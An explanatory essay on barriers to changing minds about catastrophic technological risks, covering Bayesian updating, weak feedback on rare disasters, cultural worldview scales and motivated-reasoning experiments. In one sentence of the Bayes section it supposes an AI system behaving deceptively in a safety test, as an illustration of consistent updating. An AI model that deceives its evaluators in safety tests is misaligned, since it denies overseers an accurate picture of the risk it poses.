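# Cultural Worldviews, Motivated Reasoning and Closed Communities as Barriers to Changing Minds about Catastrophic Technological Risk

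## When is failing to change one's mind about a catastrophic risk a mistake?

Researchers in psychology, political science, philosophy and forecasting study disagreement about catastrophic risks from technologies such as nuclear power, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They often borrow evidence from related disputes over climate change and gun control. On each of these topics, well-informed people read the same reports and hear the same arguments, and many end up about as far apart as they began.

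Researchers have proposed several reasons why people don't change their minds about catastrophic risks. Some point to cultural worldviews, which are people's preferences about how to order society. Surveys usually measure these on two scales, one from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to community. Others point to motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence to reach a conclusion they want for reasons other than its truth, or to communities whose members mostly hear each other. On a rival view, honest reasoners would divide in the same way if they started from different beliefs and trusted different sources.

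In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues asked why public conflict over societal risks persists when compelling scientific evidence is widely accessible. With AI, the question also applies to professionals. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists argue for four months with superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term predictions. Neither side changed the other's views much. They wrote that this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents, who revise their beliefs as probability theory requires. But people can follow probability theory and still disagree more than one might expect.

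### Bayes' rule and a gap that widens

Updating means changing how probable one thinks a claim is in response to evidence. The probability a person gives the claim before seeing a piece of evidence is that person's prior. Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, connects the prior to the belief that should follow, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.20/0.80, or 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

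odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a claim H and evidence E, it is P(E | H) / P(E | not-H). If a medical test comes back positive for 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy people, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it triples the odds of illness, whatever they were before.

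A disagreement that persists or grows after both people see the same evidence is not by itself evidence of bias. Suppose Ruth gives a catastrophe from a new technology a probability of 20% and Tom gives it 0.1%. Both then learn of a laboratory result that they agree is three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Ruth's odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%, while Tom's rise from 1:999 to 3:999, or about 0.3%. Their disagreement has grown from roughly 20 percentage points to roughly 43, although neither has made an error.

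If more results of the same strength arrive, each independent of the others, the gap goes on widening for some time before it closes.

| Results so far | Ruth | Tom | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 |
| 1 | 43% | 0.3% | 42.6 |
| 4 | 95% | 7.5% | 87.8 |
| 6 | 99.5% | 42% | 57.3 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 98% | 1.7 |

Tom needs five such results to get to about where Ruth started. Reassuring evidence narrows the gap instead. A result three times as probable if no catastrophe is coming as if one is would take Ruth from 20% to under 8% and Tom from 0.1% to about 0.03%. An observer who counted percentage points would conclude that Ruth had changed her mind and Tom had refused to, although both had divided their odds by three. Whether two people's estimates converge or diverge is therefore a poor guide to whether they are open-minded or biased.

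Failing to update is clearly a mistake when it makes a person's beliefs inconsistent. If Tom accepts the likelihood ratio of 3 but keeps his estimate at 0.1%, he contradicts himself. The error is easy to overlook because it is only a fifth of a percentage point, whereas the same error by Ruth would be 23 points. It still matters for policy because, if the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, moving from 0.1% to 0.3% raises expected deaths from 8 million to 24 million.

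It is also a mistake to let every outcome count toward the same conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) lists, among the basic consequences of conditional probability, the rule that a person's prior belief must equal the average of the beliefs they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. If deceptive behavior by an AI system in a safety test would raise someone's estimate of the danger, honest behavior in the same test must lower it, if only slightly. Someone who would grow more worried either way, because they take honest behavior as a sign of deeper cunning, breaks this rule. Someone who is reassured by a year without accidents, but would not have become more worried after an accident, breaks it too.

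Motives are harder to detect, because people with different motives can reach the same opinion. *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) distinguishes an accuracy motivation, the aim of reaching a correct conclusion, from a directional motivation, the aim of reaching a particular one. A reader with an accuracy motivation judges a report's quality without regard to whether it supports the belief at issue, while a reader with a directional motivation marks the report down because it contradicts that belief. In the paper's example, a climate skeptic rejects a scientific report and accepts an article about a climate hoax. One person might do this in order to remain a skeptic, and another because they already distrust scientists and trust the article's publisher.

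An accuracy motivation doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because people can change their minds too much on weak evidence, which is as much an error as failing to change them on strong evidence. Druckman and McGrath cite studies in which people became more convinced of climate change on unusually warm days, whatever their politics. This moved them toward the scientific consensus, but a warm afternoon is hardly evidence of climate change, since its likelihood ratio is very close to 1.

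### Why catastrophic risks give weak feedback

Ruth and Tom had the advantage of agreeing on the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the kinds of shared knowledge that make such agreement possible. People may know the objective probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, or how often such evidence turns up when it is true, or that the hypothesis logically entails the evidence. Scientists often design experiments to meet one of these conditions, and can then trace any remaining dispute to differences in priors. Doctors can try a diagnostic test on thousands of sick and healthy people, but nobody can try a safety test on AI systems from thousands of worlds and see which worlds later met with catastrophe. Without such data to settle the question, two careful people may disagree about the likelihood ratio as well as their priors.

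In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg discussed a catastrophic reactor accident with a calculated probability of around one in ten million per reactor per year. Engineers calculate such a figure by mapping the chains of component failures that could lead to disaster and combining the known failure rates of the parts. Weinberg thought the calculations suspect, partly because nobody can prove that the map includes every way a reactor can fail. Measuring the rate directly would mean building something like 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years. He called such questions trans-scientific because they are questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer.

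Less extreme accidents do leave a record. *Science and Its Limits*, a later chapter on regulating rare hazards, follows the estimates for core melts in light-water reactors. Norman Rasmussen's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 put the median probability at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). A core then melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after only about 700 reactor-years, which favored a higher figure. The next 1,500 reactor-years passed without another melt. The chance of this was 22% if the true rate was 1 in 1,000, as another analyst had suggested, and about 93% at Rasmussen's rate. The period without a melt therefore favored Rasmussen's estimate by a likelihood ratio of about 4, which people on both sides could calculate.

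There is no such record for existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Suppose Ruth spreads her 20% evenly over the next 75 years. She then sees about a 97% chance that the first ten years will pass without a catastrophe, and Tom is nearly certain that they will. Because both expect a quiet decade, living through one should lower Ruth's estimate only to about 18% and barely change Tom's. If the catastrophe does happen, the evidence will come too late for them to use.

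The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error cannot work for dangers of this kind. He added that people may find it hard to take them seriously enough, because nobody has ever witnessed such a disaster and human attitudes to risk developed through experience of smaller ones. The lack of cases also makes exaggerated fears hard to correct, since a person who overestimates an extinction risk never sees the run of false alarms that would correct an exaggerated fear of floods.

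Slow feedback also makes it hard to know whose judgment to trust. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) concluded that the likely quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, but someone forecasting extinction by 2100 gets no such feedback. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the resulting trade-off. Questions that resolve soon are of debatable relevance to the long-run danger, while the most relevant questions may take decades to resolve. They think debates about the long term tend to stall because there is no reliable way to weigh conflicting claims. Forecasters may also be less disciplined when the outcome is distant. According to the 2025 tournament paper, the lack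 of movement in participants' views is less puzzling if we assume that they looked for confirming evidence as the risk of being embarrassed by the facts receded.

Most people cannot assess a reactor design or an AI safety test, so they have to decide which experts to believe. Druckman and McGrath note that audiences judge a source on its expertise and trustworthiness, and doubt it when they suspect an ulterior motive. Readers who think that a laboratory would announce a danger whether or not one existed should give the announcement a likelihood ratio of 1 and keep their estimate of the risk unchanged. If they are wrong about the laboratory, their mistake is a belief about people and institutions, which more technical detail will not correct.

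Finally, an error has very little effect on the person who makes it. One citizen's opinion of a power plant or an AI system has almost no influence on whether it fails, but an opinion that offends friends or colleagues can do that citizen real harm. *The Tragedy of the Risk-Perception Commons*, a paper from the Cultural Cognition Project, which studies how values shape beliefs about risk, describes the result as a conflict between individual and collective rationality. Individuals do well for themselves by forming views that express their group's commitments, but society does badly when its members fail to converge on the best available science. On this account, a person who is wrong about a risk can still be judging their own interests correctly. Engineers and campaigners whose careers are tied to the risk have more at stake, but their pay and reputation depend on what employers and colleagues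 think now, and only loosely on what turns out to be true decades later.

### The competing explanations

Four explanations compete to account for gaps like the one between Ruth and Tom, and more than one may hold for the same person.

Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning directed at keeping one's standing in a group defined by shared values. Druckman and McGrath give the example of a climate change report that may threaten someone who prizes free markets because it seems to lead toward government intervention. That person then discredits the report or argues against it. The explanation predicts that people will credit or dismiss the same finding depending on whether it suits their group. It also predicts, as Kahan argued in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* (2017), that people will resist correction more when a false claim affirms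 their identity.

*Money, status or comfort.* People may also want to reach a conclusion for reasons that have nothing to do with a group's values. An engineer with shares in an AI company has a financial reason to believe its product is safe, and a researcher whose grants depend on a danger has a reason to believe it is serious. Others may prefer not to live with fear, or may hate to retract a public statement. If this explanation is right, people with the same values and information will disagree when their personal stakes differ, and their beliefs will shift when those stakes change.

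An *enclave* is a group of like-minded people who discuss a subject mainly with each other. It can sustain a belief by filtering information, so that members rarely hear the best opposing arguments, and by rewarding agreement with friendship, esteem or jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* makes a similar distinction between normative influence, in which people defer to their peers, and informational influence, in which they take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign that new evidence exists. Even a member who reasons faultlessly from the information she gets will go wrong unless she allows for how it was filtered. If this explanation is right, people's views should depend on whom they talk to, and should shift when regular conversations with outsiders replace some of those within the group.

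People who want only the truth can still disagree about a risk because they start from different priors, trust different experts and know different things. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI that leading proponents and critics made on the Lex Fridman podcast, found that the disputes were mainly about causal models, forecasts and ideas of intelligence and control, rather than moral values. This finding is consistent with disagreement that has no underlying motive but does not establish it, because the analysis covered the reasons speakers gave in public and made no claim about why they gave them. If this explanation is right, people will change their minds about as much as their own priors and trust in the source imply, even when the conclusion is inconvenient for them or their friends.

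## Do cultural worldviews predict which technological dangers people fear?

Identity-protective cognition can explain a dispute over a danger only if each side's values give it a reason to believe what it does. *Risk and Culture* (1982), by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, gives the best-known account of which values go with which fears. Researchers have tested the theory in surveys since the early 1990s, and most have found roughly the pattern that Douglas and Wildavsky expected. But critics doubt that the theory explains much, and nobody has shown that the values cause the fears.

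### Grid, group and the usefulness of danger

Douglas studied taboos before she turned to technological risk. In one of her examples, retold in *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions* (Lord, 2018), the Hima of Uganda believed that cattle would fall sick if women touched them, and that a man whose wife committed adultery would suffer a fatal arrow wound. The first belief kept women out of herding, which was men's work, and the second gave wives a reason to be faithful. Douglas thought that beliefs about danger help to enforce social rules in every society because they direct blame at people who break them. She and Wildavsky similarly saw American quarrels over pollution and nuclear power as part of a longer argument about the ideal society. *Cultural Theory and Risk*, a review of work in this tradition, also treats debates about risk as inseparable from questions of power, justice and legitimacy.

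Douglas classified societies and smaller groups on two dimensions, grid and group. Grid is how much rank and assigned roles, such as those based on sex, age or office, determine what a person may do. Group is how much members depend on each other and keep apart from outsiders. An army is high on both, and a market of independent traders is low on both. Together the dimensions give four ways of life, and the theory links each to different fears. The last column gives the legal scholar Dan Kahan's later labels for the four.

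| Grid | Group | Way of life | Dangers its followers should stress | Kahan's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Hierarchy | Crime, civil unrest and other threats to order | Hierarchical communitarian |
| Low | High | Egalitarianism | Pollution, nuclear power and other products of industry | Egalitarian communitarian |
| Low | Low | Individualism | War, overregulation and other threats to markets | Egalitarian individualist |
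| High | Low | Fatalism | No particular pattern | Hierarchical individualist |

The theory's main example was environmental warnings. It predicts that individualists will dismiss them because believing them would lead to restrictions on commerce, and that hierarchists will resist them because they imply that the people in charge are incompetent. Egalitarians, who already regard industry as a source of inequality, should find them easy to believe. On this theory, how fearful people are depends on the kind of danger, so someone unconcerned about nuclear waste may be very worried about crime.

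*Risk and Culture* argues that fear of catastrophe helps hold together egalitarian groups that people join by choice. Douglas and Wildavsky called these groups sects, and Douglas later preferred the word enclaves, by which she meant egalitarian groups with a firm boundary. Such groups are fragile because unhappy members can leave, and because members insist on equality, so no leader has the authority to settle quarrels or make anyone contribute. But members draw a sharp line between the good people inside and a corrupt world outside. If they believe that world is heading for catastrophe, leaving looks disloyal and foolish. A vast, hidden and irreversible danger is best for keeping members, because it calls for commitment now and everyday experience can't refute it. Douglas and Wildavsky applied this argument to the American environmental movement, and some readers rejected the book as an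 attack on environmentalists.

The obvious objection is that this explains a belief by its usefulness to the group. A warning may keep members together, but that doesn't explain how they came to believe it or how they recognize which risks will help. Lord reports that the anthropologist Åsa Boholm considers the reasoning circular, because it says that people select the risks that justify their way of life because those risks justify their way of life.

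The argument can survive the objection if it comes with a mechanism. Suppose that voluntary groups take up all sorts of causes, and that groups without a catastrophe to warn about lose their members and dissolve. The surviving groups would then be alarmed ones, although nobody had adopted an alarm for its usefulness. Douglas worked on feedback loops like this in *How Institutions Think* (1986). But this version is about which groups last, so testing it would require records of the groups that failed as well as those that survived. It also has no bearing on whether a warning is true. A group may be held together by a real danger, and its members may have joined because they had already concluded that the danger was real.

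### Turning the theory into survey questions

Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, used surveys of people in San Francisco and Oakland to make the first scales for measuring worldviews. He made separate scales for hierarchy, individualism and egalitarianism, and later added one for fatalism. People who scored high on different scales tended to worry about different things. But as Kahan points out in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, many people scored high on worldviews that should exclude each other, and the theory makes no definite prediction about somebody who is both a hierarchist and an egalitarian.

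The scales also overlapped with the fears they were meant to predict. On three of the eight egalitarianism items, respondents judge whether racial injustice, American interference abroad and the misuse of scientific knowledge are very serious problems. All three topics are also among the 36 social concerns that Dake set out to explain. Someone who calls racial injustice a serious problem in one part of a questionnaire will probably do so in another, whatever their idea of a good society.

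Kahan and his colleagues replaced these scales with two, one for each of Douglas's dimensions. Each person gets a single position on each scale, so nobody can be at both ends. People say how far they agree with 30 statements in the full version, or 12 in a shorter one, with six per scale. On one scale, agreeing that "the government interferes far too much in our everyday lives" moves a person toward individualism, while agreeing that society must see that everyone's basic needs are met moves them toward community. On the other, agreeing that "we have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country" moves them toward hierarchy, while supporting a more equal distribution of wealth moves them toward equality.

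The Cultural Cognition Project treats these answers as indicators of a disposition that researchers cannot observe directly. No single answer matters much, but the answers should be consistent with one another. Researchers usually measure this consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the items on a scale agree more closely, and they generally want at least 0.7. The short scales reached 0.76 for individualism and 0.84 for hierarchy in an American sample.

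Two scales can each be consistent and still measure much the same thing. Douglas's dimensions are independent, but the correlation between Kahan's two scales in American samples has ranged from about 0.3 to 0.74, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If scores on both scales follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.74 would mean that about three-quarters of people in the more hierarchical half of the population are also in the more individualist half, so most people would fall into just two of the four ways of life.

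Kahan (2010), in *Fixing the Communications Failures*, defines cultural cognition as the influence of group values about equality, authority, individualism and community on beliefs about risk. Besides changing the original theory's measurement, Kahan drops fatalism, which he thinks may be a personality trait rather than a way of life, and replaces it with hierarchical individualism. His example is a cowboy who resents outside interference with his ranch but expects his wife, children and ranch hands to keep to their roles. Such a man would dismiss global warming and worry a lot about moral decline.

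Kahan also assumes that worldviews belong to individuals and are fairly stable. Other followers of Douglas, notably Steve Rayner, thought they belonged to institutions, so that a person might take one view of risk at the office and another at home. Kahan suggested settling the question by moving people at random between settings such as power plants, universities and trading floors to see whether their fears changed, but he knew of nobody who had tried this.

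Finally, Kahan's explanation appeals to psychological processes in a group's members, such as the wish to keep their standing or the habit of trusting experts who seem to share their values, rather than to the needs of the group. This deals with Boholm's objection, but it loses Douglas's focus on how people live together. Kahan's scales measure how people think society should be, which may not match how they live. Lord describes a British study in which belonging to a religious organization was not associated with any particular worldview, although hierarchists should have been the most likely to join. Surveys of unconnected individuals therefore can't test Douglas's account of sects, which depends on how the members of a small group treat each other.

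### Nuclear power and nanotechnology

In American surveys, egalitarian communitarians worry most about nuclear power and hierarchical individualists worry least, as predicted. Climate change and air pollution divide people in the same way. Kahan reports that worldviews explained differences on such issues better than education, income, personality or political ideology did. Worldviews also accounted for the well-known tendency of white men to rate environmental risks lower than everyone else does. In a national sample of 1,800 people, this gap came entirely from the extreme skepticism of white men with hierarchical values.

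The same people fear both climate change and nuclear power, even though reactors produce electricity with very little carbon dioxide. Kahan's explanation is that both fears count against industry and the people who run it. A simpler explanation is that environmental organizations spent decades warning about both, and people who trusted those organizations believed them. Americans had also had plenty of time before these surveys to learn which side people like themselves were on.

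Nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter on the scale of atoms and molecules, offered a way around that difficulty, because about 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. Polls showed that the few who knew about it were mostly in favor, so some commentators expected support to grow as the public learned more. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2009) tested that expectation on 1,850 people in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*. They gave one group only a definition of nanotechnology and another group balanced information about its risks and benefits, then asked everyone whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

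In the study's statistical model, 61% of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians who were given only a definition thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Among people who read the balanced information, the figure was 86% for hierarchical individualists and 23% for egalitarian communitarians, so the information had produced a gap of 63 percentage points.

The experiment also showed why the polls were misleading. People who already knew about nanotechnology were also unusually unworried about the other hazards on the questionnaire, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, mad cow disease and guns. Knowing about nanotechnology is very unlikely to make guns seem safe. People who were both hierarchical and individualistic were the most likely to say they knew about nanotechnology. They probably read about it and approved of it because they liked technology.

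This is good evidence that balanced information can divide people who have no settled opinion on a subject, but weaker evidence that their worldviews cause the division. The researchers assigned the information at random but could not assign worldviews, so another difference between the two groups might have been responsible. The Nanotechnology Project noted at the time that liberals and conservatives also moved apart when they read the information, and that differences emerged between white and African American respondents. The result also does not establish motivated reasoning. People who had never heard of nanotechnology could still have had views about whether new technologies generally turn out well and whether companies are honest about them, and those views would have affected which half of the information they found convincing.

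John Gastil, one of the researchers, thought it fair to expect that once nanotechnology became prominent, the public might divide over it as they had over nuclear power. The experiment shows only that this could happen. Its participants read the information on their own, but a public controversy also requires politicians, campaigners and journalists to take up the issue.

### How much do worldviews explain?

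The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg was the most persistent critic of this research. Sjöberg (1998), in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, accepted that worldviews and fears were related but thought the relationship too weak to be of much interest. In his review of mainly European studies that used Dake's type of scale, worldviews explained only about 5% of the variance in perceived risk. Some of the theory's defenders blamed unreliable scales, but Sjöberg calculated that correcting for this would raise the figure only to 7%.

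Variance measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. Suppose a researcher guesses how much each person fears nuclear power, knowing only the average. If worldviews explain 5% of the variance, learning everyone's worldview would reduce the average squared error of those guesses by 5%. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so 5% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22.

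The same correlation can look negligible or substantial depending on who is compared. If egalitarianism and fear both follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.22, someone in the more egalitarian half of the population has about a 57% chance of being in the more fearful half, which is little better than a coin toss. But if someone more egalitarian than 98% of the population is compared with someone more hierarchical than 98%, the egalitarian will be the more fearful of the two about 74% of the time. Sjöberg objected to the second kind of comparison because researchers can always find an effect by choosing groups that are extreme enough. The nanotechnology figures of 86% and 23% also describe opposed types, and many people fall between them.

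Worldview explains only a small share of the variance in people's fears, so it is a poor guide to what a particular person fears. Most of the differences between people must come from other sources, including their trust in institutions, their experience and how carelessly they answer surveys. We therefore cannot infer from someone's fear of a technology that they dislike markets, or from their lack of fear that they are defending the powerful.

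Worldviews could still matter in politics even if they explain only a small share of the variation in what people fear. People at the extremes may be the ones who join campaigns and write to legislators. If so, comparing the extremes is relevant to the public conflict that Douglas and Wildavsky wanted to explain. An average over many hazards also includes some on which the theory predicts no division. And the figure depends on the sample, since worldviews can explain little among people who mostly share one.

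In his own American test, Sjöberg gave Dake's original scales to 141 members of a church organization in Fresno, California, 79% of them college graduates and about 60% self-described liberals. Their worldviews correlated with their concerns in much the same pattern that Dake had found some 15 years earlier, so the pattern was not a fluke. Egalitarianism correlated at 0.36 with concern about the dangers of technology and at 0.59 with concern about racial injustice, though the second correlation may partly reflect the overlap in Dake's items. On average, according to Lord, worldviews predicted just 3.4% of the variance.

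Sjöberg also found that hierarchy and individualism were almost interchangeable. Concerns that rose with one also rose with the other, and fell with egalitarianism. An ordinary measure of liberalism, based on support for 20 policies, sorted the 36 concerns in nearly the same way. In Fresno, at least, the worldview scales added little to what could be learned by asking about politics. Trust in officials to handle a problem was related to a wider range of concerns than any worldview.

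A later meta-analysis of 17 studies, which Lord summarizes, found average correlations with perceived environmental risk of 0.20 for egalitarianism, −0.13 for individualism and −0.08 for hierarchy. All three have the predicted sign, but even the largest accounts for only 4% of the variance in perceived risk.

Kahan's scales have generally predicted better than Dake's, which Lord gave as a reason to prefer them. But most such comparisons are between results from different groups of people. When the same American respondents answered Kahan's questions and an improved set in Dake's style, then rated ten hazards, the improved set explained more of the variation in ratings after accounting for age, sex and similar characteristics. By the usual conventions, it had at least a small effect on all ten hazards, while Kahan's scales reached that level on only five and did best on climate change. Neither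 set was consistently better at predicting whether a worldview would raise or lower people's fears. Both might have done better if respondents had rated the danger to society, which the theory is about, rather than the danger to themselves.

### Outside the United States

Douglas intended grid and group to apply everywhere, but Kahan's questions came from interviews with Americans, and Douglas remarked on how American they seemed. According to Lord, the questions worked reasonably well in Switzerland and Canada. In China, neither Kahan's items nor Dake's grouped together as intended. A shortened version in Austria put hierarchy and individualism on one scale and equality and community on another, and neither scale was reliable. The hierarchy and individualism scales were more reliable in England, with alphas of 0.76 and 0.73, but less so than in the United States, where the alphas were 0.88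 and 0.84.

Kahan had expected this. He argued that there is no reason to expect Swedes or Brazilians to react as Americans do to a statement about welfare cheats, and that researchers should write new questions for each country. He also thought that the disputed dangers would vary between countries, since guns don't have the same meaning in England as in the United States. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If the scales fail to predict fears in some country, the questions may be wrong, or people there may not be divided over those dangers.

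Lord followed this suggestion and wrote new scales for the United Kingdom, with statements about obedience to parents, ethnic minorities, sex education and government surveillance. He tested them alongside Kahan's scales on 1,533 people. For nuclear power, the American pattern almost disappeared. After controlling for left–right politics, Kahan's hierarchy scale had a correlation of −0.16 with fear of nuclear power, accounting for less than 3% of the variance, and his individualism scale had no significant relationship with it. Neither of Lord's scales predicted this fear any better.

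The new hierarchy scale did much better with Islamist terrorism, explaining 18% of the variance, compared with under 4% for Kahan's. But three of the new scale's nine statements are about ethnic minorities and immigrants, and someone uneasy about immigration may well fear Islamist terrorism without generally preferring a hierarchical society.

Lord then tested whether worldviews cause fears, which a correlation cannot show. If they do, making people more egalitarian should make them more worried about climate change and less worried about threats to social order. After a small pilot with students, he ran an experiment on 594 British adults. One group read a passage, presented as a quotation from a recent report, saying that most people in Britain support equality. This group also answered questions about their own death, because some psychologists believe that thoughts of death make people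 hold more firmly to their culture's values.

The passage did not make them more egalitarian. The average hierarchy score was 3.50 in this group and 3.58 in the control group, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Their fears of the six contested dangers, taken together, did not differ significantly either. Lord looked separately at the minority who had found the passage convincing. They were more worried than the control group about climate change, as the theory predicts, but also about teenage pregnancy, which is the opposite of what it predicts. This comparison is also no longer randomized, because the people who were convinced may already have differed from the rest.

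The passage did not change people's worldviews, so the experiment could not show how such a change would affect their fears. Lord thought this was most likely because worldviews are too stable for a few minutes' reading to alter, which fits Kahan's view of them better than Rayner's. The evidence that worldviews cause these fears still comes from correlations, and from experiments like the nanotechnology study that change the information people receive but not their values.

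## Do people bend evidence to protect their group identity?

Identity-protective cognition is one possible explanation of how people's values become linked to their fears about technology. Surveys of worldviews can't test it directly, so researchers have mostly used experiments in which members of opposing groups judge the same evidence.

Research on motivated reasoning has produced three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that people judge unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence, and experiments support it well. The second is that skilled reasoners are the most biased, but most independent retests have failed to confirm it. The third is that evidence against a belief can strengthen it, but this seems to happen only in unusual conditions.

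### Building a case for the conclusion one wants

The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account of motivated reasoning in *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990). To answer almost any question, people have to choose which of their beliefs to consult and how to reason from them. People with an accuracy motivation choose the beliefs and methods that seem most appropriate, while people with a directional motivation choose those that seem most likely to produce the conclusion they want. An engineer who wants a reactor to be safe might recall that it has run smoothly for years, and question whether technicians properly carried out a test that gave worrying results. Both steps are reasonable in themselves, so the engineer may not notice any bias.

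Kunda argued that people who want to reach a conclusion have to construct a justification that seems reasonable, and are less likely to reach it if they can't. Motives should therefore matter most where the evidence is ambiguous, as it usually is for catastrophes that have never happened. On Kunda's account, clever people might also deceive themselves more easily, because they are better at constructing justifications.

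Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, restates the idea in terms of Bayes' rule, with a person's identity changing the likelihood ratio they assign to evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben both give a disaster at a new kind of plant a probability of 20%, and both read a report that is three times as likely if the disaster is coming as if it is not. Ana's friends already worry about the plant, and she gives the report its proper likelihood ratio of 3. Ben's friends scoff at such worries, and he gives it a ratio of 1. Ana's estimate rises to 43%, while Ben's stays at 20%. After five independent reports of the same strength, Ana is at 98% and Ben is still at 20%. As long as Ben gives every report a ratio of 1, no amount of evidence will bring them to the same estimate. Ruth and Tom would eventually have reached one because they agreed on what each result was worth.

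Kahan distinguishes bending evidence to protect group identity from confirmation bias, in which the weight people give evidence depends on what they already believe rather than on what their group believes. The two are hard to tell apart because most people already agree with their group. Kahan prefers to test for the effect of identity by keeping the evidence the same and randomly changing which group it appears to favor. If people then judge the evidence differently, identity must be affecting the weight they give it.

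Kahan also argues that this bias can be rational for ordinary citizens, who lose more by offending friends and colleagues than by being wrong about a risk. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who admits to worrying about climate change, and an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. Colleagues might avoid either of them.

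This argument explains why people would express their group's opinion, but not why they would believe it. The refinery worker could worry in private and say nothing at work. The argument can explain beliefs only if pretending is harder or riskier than believing. Kahan answers that the process is mostly unconscious, and that sincere beliefs reliably lead people to act in ways that show whose side they are on. This is plausible, but the examples of the refinery worker and the professor don't measure what dissenters lose. The 2012 paper presents the argument as a provisional interpretation that needs experimental testing.

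### Do people judge unwelcome evidence more harshly?

In the classic experiment, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 undergraduates who either supported or opposed the death penalty. Each student read about two supposed studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters crime and the other that it does not. Both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and they reported that their views had moved further apart.

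But there is no agreed answer to how convincing a study is, so the experiment could not show which students had judged badly. Kahan and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment on numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. They gave people a table with only one correct reading. In one version, the table described a skin cream trial.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
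| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

About 75% of the patients who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who did not, so patients did worse with the cream. Many people notice that 223 is the largest number in the table and conclude that the cream works. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which made the cream look effective. A third and a fourth group saw the numbers presented as results on crime in cities with and without a gun-control law, with the headings swapped for one of the two groups.

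According to the summary in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), politics had no effect on how people read the skin-cream table. When the table was about gun control, liberal Democrats tended to get the answer right if it showed that the law worked, and conservative Republicans if it showed that the law failed.

This bias appeared again when it was retested. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, showed 2,355 Americans a table with the same numbers, presented as data on one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. Some may have been more careful with a result because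 it surprised them, but the difference was still about 8 points after Stagnaro and colleagues adjusted for people's prior beliefs about the policy.

Connor and colleagues found a similar bias among 746 people, most of them British, who read a table about whether a stricter entry policy had reduced radicalization among immigrants. Egalitarians and communitarians were less likely to get the answer right when the table showed that the stricter policy had worked. The statistical evidence was weaker than in the American study, but it suggests that the bias is not limited to American party politics.

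However, bias was a smaller problem than poor arithmetic. Only 45% of Connor's participants read the skin-cream table correctly, even though skin cream has no bearing on anyone's identity. For the immigration table, 40% did, and the difference could have been due to chance.

People's judgments of evidence can also depend on the policy presented with it. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues tested this on about 3,000 people, half in the United States and half in England, in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*. Everyone read an article, based on real papers, reporting that carbon dioxide would stay in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought. Before that, one group read a news story in which scientists called for stricter limits on emissions, another read one in which scientists called for more investment in geoengineering (large-scale technology to counteract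 warming), and a control group read about how a town would pay for its traffic lights.

Hierarchical individualists found the article more credible after reading about geoengineering than after reading about emission limits, and egalitarian communitarians found it less credible, even though a proposed remedy has no bearing on how well researchers have measured carbon dioxide. Each group's ratings shifted by about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the gap between them narrowed but remained large.

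The results are less encouraging than Kahan and colleagues suggest when they present this as a promising way to reduce polarization. About half of the narrowing came from egalitarian communitarians becoming more skeptical of sound evidence. The two sides were also no closer after the geoengineering story than after the one about traffic lights. In the American sample, the story about emission limits drove them further apart, and the geoengineering story did not. The experiment also does not show that people were protecting their standing in a group, because some may just have disliked the remedy and become suspicious of the evidence that it was needed.

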